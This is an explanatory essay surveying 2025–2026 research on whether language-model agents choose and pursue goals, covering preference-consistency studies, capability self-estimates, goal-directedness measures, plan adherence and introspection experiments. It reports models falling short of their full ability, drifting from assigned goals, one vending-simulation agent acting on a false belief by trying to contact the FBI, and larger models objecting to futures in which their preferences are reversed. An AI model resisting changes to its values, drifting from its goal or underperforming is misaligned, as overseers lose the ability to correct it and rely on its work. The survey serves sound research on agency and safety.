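The robot should practise stacking blocks, because that is where it is improving. It isn't improving at the goal it has already mastered or the one it can't reach, so improvement is a rough measure of value and attainability together. Atkinson's formula for human achievement also favours goals of middling difficulty, but it would score tossing the coin the same as stacking the blocks, because the robot has recently succeeded at each half the time. A robot that looks for improvement will soon stop tossing the coin, because it doesn't get better with practice. However, it may also give up a hard goal that needs a hundred failures before the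 first success.

These signals measure how useful a goal is for learning, not whether anyone wants the result. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that a robot may spend its time on whatever it finds interesting, search through somebody's bag, or break fragile objects. They propose giving the robot a "purpose", meaning what its designer or user wants from it. The robot represents this purpose as a general desire, such as having fruit sorted into different containers, and then looks for specific goals that satisfy it, such as putting the bananas in a basket in one kitchen and the apples in a pot in another.

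The robot still has to form the right desire from its instructions. If it takes "sort the fruit" to mean "empty the fruit bowl", it could choose a sensible sequence of goals, recover from every dropped apple, and leave all the fruit unsorted in one bag.

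## Do language-model agents set goals, pursue them, or both?

A language-model agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools and memory so it can pursue a task over many steps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of the task.

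Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language-model agents select some goals themselves, and that they pursue goals less reliably than many people assume. Many people think these agents have volition but no motivation, because users and developers supply the goals and the agents only carry them out.

### What agents do without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (September 2025), Szeider told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The models were GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each had three runs of ten cycles, with memory that carried over between cycles and a human operator it could message.

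GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent studied how ants use scent trails to find routes, then came up with a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it spent the last cycle checking the code by hand and found four bugs. Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature in every run, while Grok 4 did something different each time.

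The o3 agent pursued one line of work for most of the run, which looks like volition. Whether it also chose its goal is less clear. The prompt called the agent "designed for continuous exploration", so exploring was not its own idea, but the prompt also told it to choose what to explore, and a pupil asked for an essay on any subject still chooses the subject. A stronger reason for doubt is that motivation involves weighing options, and Szeider reports no sign that the agent compared ants with anything else.

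Three runs per model are also too few to establish a stable tendency, especially because Szeider used settings that make most models' output less random. He attributes the patterns to training data and design rather than to self-awareness.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

If agents select goals by how desirable they are, their preferences should be fairly consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this in February 2025 with 23 models, including GPT-4o. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, using this formula:

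probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. If x has an average utility of 2 and y has an average utility of 1, and σ is 1 for both, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, and these models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

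These were stated preferences, though, because nothing happened when a model picked the parrot. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing might give consistent answers without wanting any of the things it picks, as a person can when filling in a survey on a friend's behalf. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had increasingly similar preferences, and suspected that overlapping training data was the reason.

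Preferences that guide action would be better evidence of motivation. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time, but they were still only answering questions, not acting.

Later studies often found a gap between what models say and what they do. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), most models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but picked the algorithm when something depended on the choice. Claude 3 Haiku was 8.5 times as likely to favour the human when rating trust as when choosing. Those models were old, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reported a "utility-behavior gap" in seven newer ones, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and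 GPT-5.4-mini. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94% of the model's other stated choices on that subject, yet the paper argues that such preferences fail to work as incentives.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that people's stated preferences often differ from their behaviour too. Researchers have therefore studied what models actually choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) tests models' choices between pairs of real-world tasks and cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in such choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) found that models' investment choices rarely formed cycles. However, the models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), and the paper leaves open whether the same preferences would hold with longer reasoning.

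### Do models know what they can do?

The other half of motivation is judging feasibility. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't. Newer models were not generally better at telling the two apart, although Claude models had been improving.

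In a second experiment, the researchers offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could accept or decline each one, and earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. If p is the chance of success, a contract is worth:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

A contract is worth accepting when the model has a better than even chance of completing it. The researchers selected contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. A model that put its chances at 80% would expect to earn 60 cents per contract, but would earn about nothing on average if it accepted them all.

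Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and made roughly zero profit. But given their own estimates of success, all the models made decisions close to what expected utility theory recommends. The models weighed both desirability and feasibility but misjudged feasibility.

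This is the most direct evidence here that models can do what this report calls motivation, but it has limits. Barkan and colleagues decided what success was worth, so the models did not have to find anything desirable for themselves. They also inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions they were trying to explain, which makes a good fit easier to get. Finally, they switched off the models' extended reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before estimating its chances.

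### Do agents try as hard as they can?

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations with the following measure:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

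In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block was unreliable, so the model needed several, and it could take as many as it liked. The researchers separately tested how well the model could measure a single block, then calculated how tall a tower it should manage. Suppose random choices produce a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should give 17 cm, and its actual tower is 16.5 cm. The model has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choices, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its tower is as tall as its measuring skill should give.

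Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability, and most of the others fell clearly short. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". The larger tasks also gave the models more text to keep track of, but the researchers found that this did not explain the decline.

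Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt said "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Encouragement closed only part of the gap.

This looks like weak volition, since the model has the goal and the ability but stops too soon. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have given models other goals, such as keeping answers short or finishing quickly. A model that stops measuring after one try may be pursuing one of those instead. The sceptic about human volition similarly argues that someone who stays up late with their phone is doing what attracts them more.

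### Do agents follow their own plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B write a plan before starting a task. The harness then kept the plan in the prompt but let the model choose its actions one at a time. An agent counted as keeping its plan if it carried out every checkable step in the order it had listed them, even if it took other actions in between.

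On three of the four sets of tasks, agents kept their plans in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. (The abstract's range of 22–45% leaves out Gemma's result on software repairs.) On the fourth, a set of website tasks called WebArena, they kept their plans in 42–68% of runs. Agents kept longer plans less often. In text-based household tasks, Gemma kept half of its plans with four or five steps but 5% of those with six or seven.

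These percentages are rough, because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. Two human judges agreed at only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program that checked the plans agreed with the judges about as well as they agreed with each other.

It also isn't obvious that the agents should have kept their plans. The table compares how often two of the models succeeded with no plan, with a plan in the prompt, and with a harness that made them follow a fixed plan.

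| Model and tasks | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed plan enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, household | 44% | 48% | 56% |
| DeepSeek, WebArena | 46% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, software | 38% | 36% | 37% |
| Gemma, household | 11% | 15% | 52% |
| Gemma, WebArena | 32% | 30% | 29% |
| Gemma, software | 13% | 13% | 25% |

Having a plan in the prompt made little difference. Enforcing the plan helped Gemma a great deal with household tasks but made DeepSeek worse on websites, where a page may not look the way the agent expected and abandoning the plan may be sensible. The enforcing harness also differs from the ordinary one in other ways, so we can't attribute all of Gemma's improvement to commitment.

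Oota and colleagues highlight a much larger gain, from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek on household tasks. The gain came from a harness that carried out several candidate plans and kept the most promising result. This is a good way to get tasks done, but it provides little evidence about whether agents keep to a plan.

### Knowing better and doing otherwise

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a maze where it had to collect a key and open a door to get through. In three cases reported in October 2026, the model walked into a wall even though it could correctly say, when asked, that a wall was in the way.

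This may not be akrasia, although it resembles it. The researchers asked about the wall in a separate exchange, so the model may not have used that information when it chose its move. Bayne's preoccupied father, who left his son asleep in the car, also failed to use something he knew, and we would not say that he acted against his judgement.

The researchers also tried to measure the gap between belief and action across 3,194 moves. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best available move. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

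This suggests that reasoning brings action closer to belief, but the first figure is unreliable. When the model had to move immediately, the inferred values predicted only 29% of its moves in unfamiliar positions, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. Part of the apparent gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values.

In a more informative experiment, researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it pick a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning stating that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had been less than 70% confident in its first choice, it always switched. When it was at least 95% confident, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in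 fewer than 10% of cases.

So the model seems to settle on a move, but its choice is easy to change. Someone who has decided to run by the river would not usually switch because a stranger said the canal was correct, but the comparison is a little unfair because the inserted sentence appeared as part of the model's own reasoning. People would probably be easier to sway if someone could insert thoughts into their reasoning.

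### Longer tasks

Agents have nonetheless become much better at long tasks. In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The length of task that agents could complete half the time had been doubling roughly every seven months. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Tasks that long require an agent to correct mistakes and return to unfinished steps, both of which belong to volition.

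An agent also has more time to drift from its goal during a long task. In May 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job and then exposed them to competing goals. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text.

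In Vending-Bench, a simulation from February 2025, agents ran a vending-machine business for months of simulated time. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent wrongly decided that the business had closed. It persisted in acting on this belief, and tried to report to the FBI that it was still being charged a daily fee.

### Are these failures of volition?

Some of these failures resemble human ones. Kuhl thought the main function of volition was to shield a goal from competing goals, and Arike's agents failed to do this. But the agents' tendency to repeat patterns makes them more like Bratman's absent-minded cyclist, who means to stop at the bookshop but rides home out of habit, than like someone who is tempted away from a goal.

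Other causes have no close human equivalent. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) points out that a language model keeps no record of one exchange when it begins the next, so the harness has to supply the goal again each time. If the harness shortens the text and drops the goal, the agent will stop pursuing it, however firmly it seemed committed. The model also chooses words partly at random, so it may follow a plan in one run and depart from it in another with the same prompt. Small changes in the prompt's wording can also lead to very different behaviour.

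One way to test whether an agent has trouble acting on its goals, as people do, is to see whether if-then plans help it too. A researcher could give one group of agents the goal of building the tallest tower and give another group the same goal with a plan, such as "If I have measured a block fewer than five times, I will measure it again." If the plan helped even when the first group's prompt also mentioned measuring each block five times, the benefit would come at least partly from the plan's if-then form, not just its advice. Human studies of such plans, called implementation intentions, make similar comparisons.

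### Does a model know what it meant to say?

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models compare what they have written with what they had been about to write. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. He then repeated the test, but planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's internal activity before the word appeared. This made the model more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason for it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

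The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer can't have depended only on whether the word fitted the sentence. It also depended on the model's own earlier state, as we would expect if the model was checking the word against an intention. But the planted pattern might just have made "bread" seem more relevant to everything that followed. William Banks and Eve Isham's participants likewise relied partly on a misleading beep to work out when they had decided to press a button.

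The ability is also unreliable. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time. Ely Hahami and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did equally well with the same method. But its performance collapsed when they changed the question, for example by making it multiple choice.

Even a reliable version of this ability would be closer to agentive awareness than to reflective self-awareness. Recognising that you didn't mean to say "bread" is like noticing that your leg has kicked by itself, and involves no opinion about whether your goals are worth having. Barkan's contracts also count against the asymmetry thesis that setting a goal requires self-awareness and carrying it out does not. The models chose contracts consistently while knowing rather little about their own abilities.

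### Are these agents really agents?

In April 2025, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore argued in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack even basic agency. They contrasted these systems with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They said an AI system works within objectives that others have specified in advance and can't adapt to new situations by itself.

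The bacterium is an awkward example, because it didn't choose survival as its goal either. Formosa and colleagues could answer that survival at least matters to the bacterium, since it will die if it fails. That difference is real but separate from the objection that someone else specified the goal. The claim about adaptation also seems too strong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became choosier about contracts after a few failures, though what it learned would last only while the record of those failures stayed in its prompt.

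A second view is that functional goals are enough, so a system has an outcome as a goal if it reliably steers towards that outcome and finds another way when something blocks it. Boddy and Joseph (2025) take this kind of approach in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. They treat agency as a matter of degree and propose measuring how consistent a system's preferences are, how well it operates without supervision, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They want to read these properties from a model's internal activity and adjust them with "agency sliders", but they have not yet tested the idea.

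This approach is useful for safety, because a system that resists being switched off is dangerous whether or not philosophers would call it an agent. It also lets us describe a system as strong in one respect and weak in another. But behaviour can mislead us about persistence. The robot looked committed even though it was recalculating at every step, so Boddy and Joseph are right to want to look inside the system as well.

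Perrier and Bennett raise the more basic problem that we often can't say what the agent is. It could be the model, the model with its harness, or the character a particular prompt brings out. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In that case, "Does it want to help?" may have one answer for the role and another for the model playing it.

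After the tenth cycle of his study, Szeider replaced the model in each agent with a different one, which inherited the agent's memory and history. He then asked the agent to rate its own conscious experience from 1 to 10. With GPT-5's history, GPT-5 gave an average rating of 1, while Sonnet 4 gave 7.3. It is hard to say whether Sonnet 4 was rating its own experience or that of the agent whose history it had inherited.

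The question about goals still has meaning, though. We can ask whether a company wants to expand without assuming that each of its employees does, as long as we say which we mean. Opus 4.1's inclination towards philosophy seems to belong to the model, because it appeared in three runs with separate memories. The o3 agent's pheromone project was partly in its stored notes, so a different model given those notes might well have continued it. If so, much of the motivation came from the model, while the harness provided part of the volition by keeping the project going from one cycle to the next.

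### Does it matter where a goal came from?

Agents can choose whether to adopt a goal that someone else supplies, so getting their goals from people does not mean they have no motivation. If Nora's doctor tells her to take up running, she still has to weigh the suggestion and decide. An agent that declines a contract because it expects to fail has also made a choice, even though someone else set the price.

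A defender of the claim can reply that the agent's standards for selecting goals also come from people, through training. But people don't choose their first standards either. Evolution gave us a taste for sugar, and our parents taught us to care about good manners long before we could judge whether they were right.

A goal can seem to be an agent's own even if someone produced it on purpose. Breeders deliberately produced dogs that love to herd sheep, but a sheepdog's wish to herd seems no less its own than a wolf's wish to hunt, which evolution produced without any purpose. Developers also train models on purpose, but they don't choose everything that training produces. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in some countries far more than in others, which OpenAI presumably did not intend.

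Formosa and colleagues offer a better argument. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot examine or change. The comparison may show that a model's values are not authentic, but it doesn't show that the model has no goals. A woman raised to believe that she should always obey her husband still has goals, and may pursue them with determination.

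Their argument also depends on how much models can revise their values. A person who leaves a strict home can meet other people, read other books and slowly come to want different things. A model can criticise its own values in a conversation, but this normally doesn't affect the next conversation unless developers use the criticism in training. This is a large practical difference from human upbringing, though better memory could reduce it.

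A model's reluctance to change does not prove that its values are not its own. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to object more to these futures, especially when the preference was strong. Most parents would also refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, and we still regard that care as their own, even though evolution shaped it.
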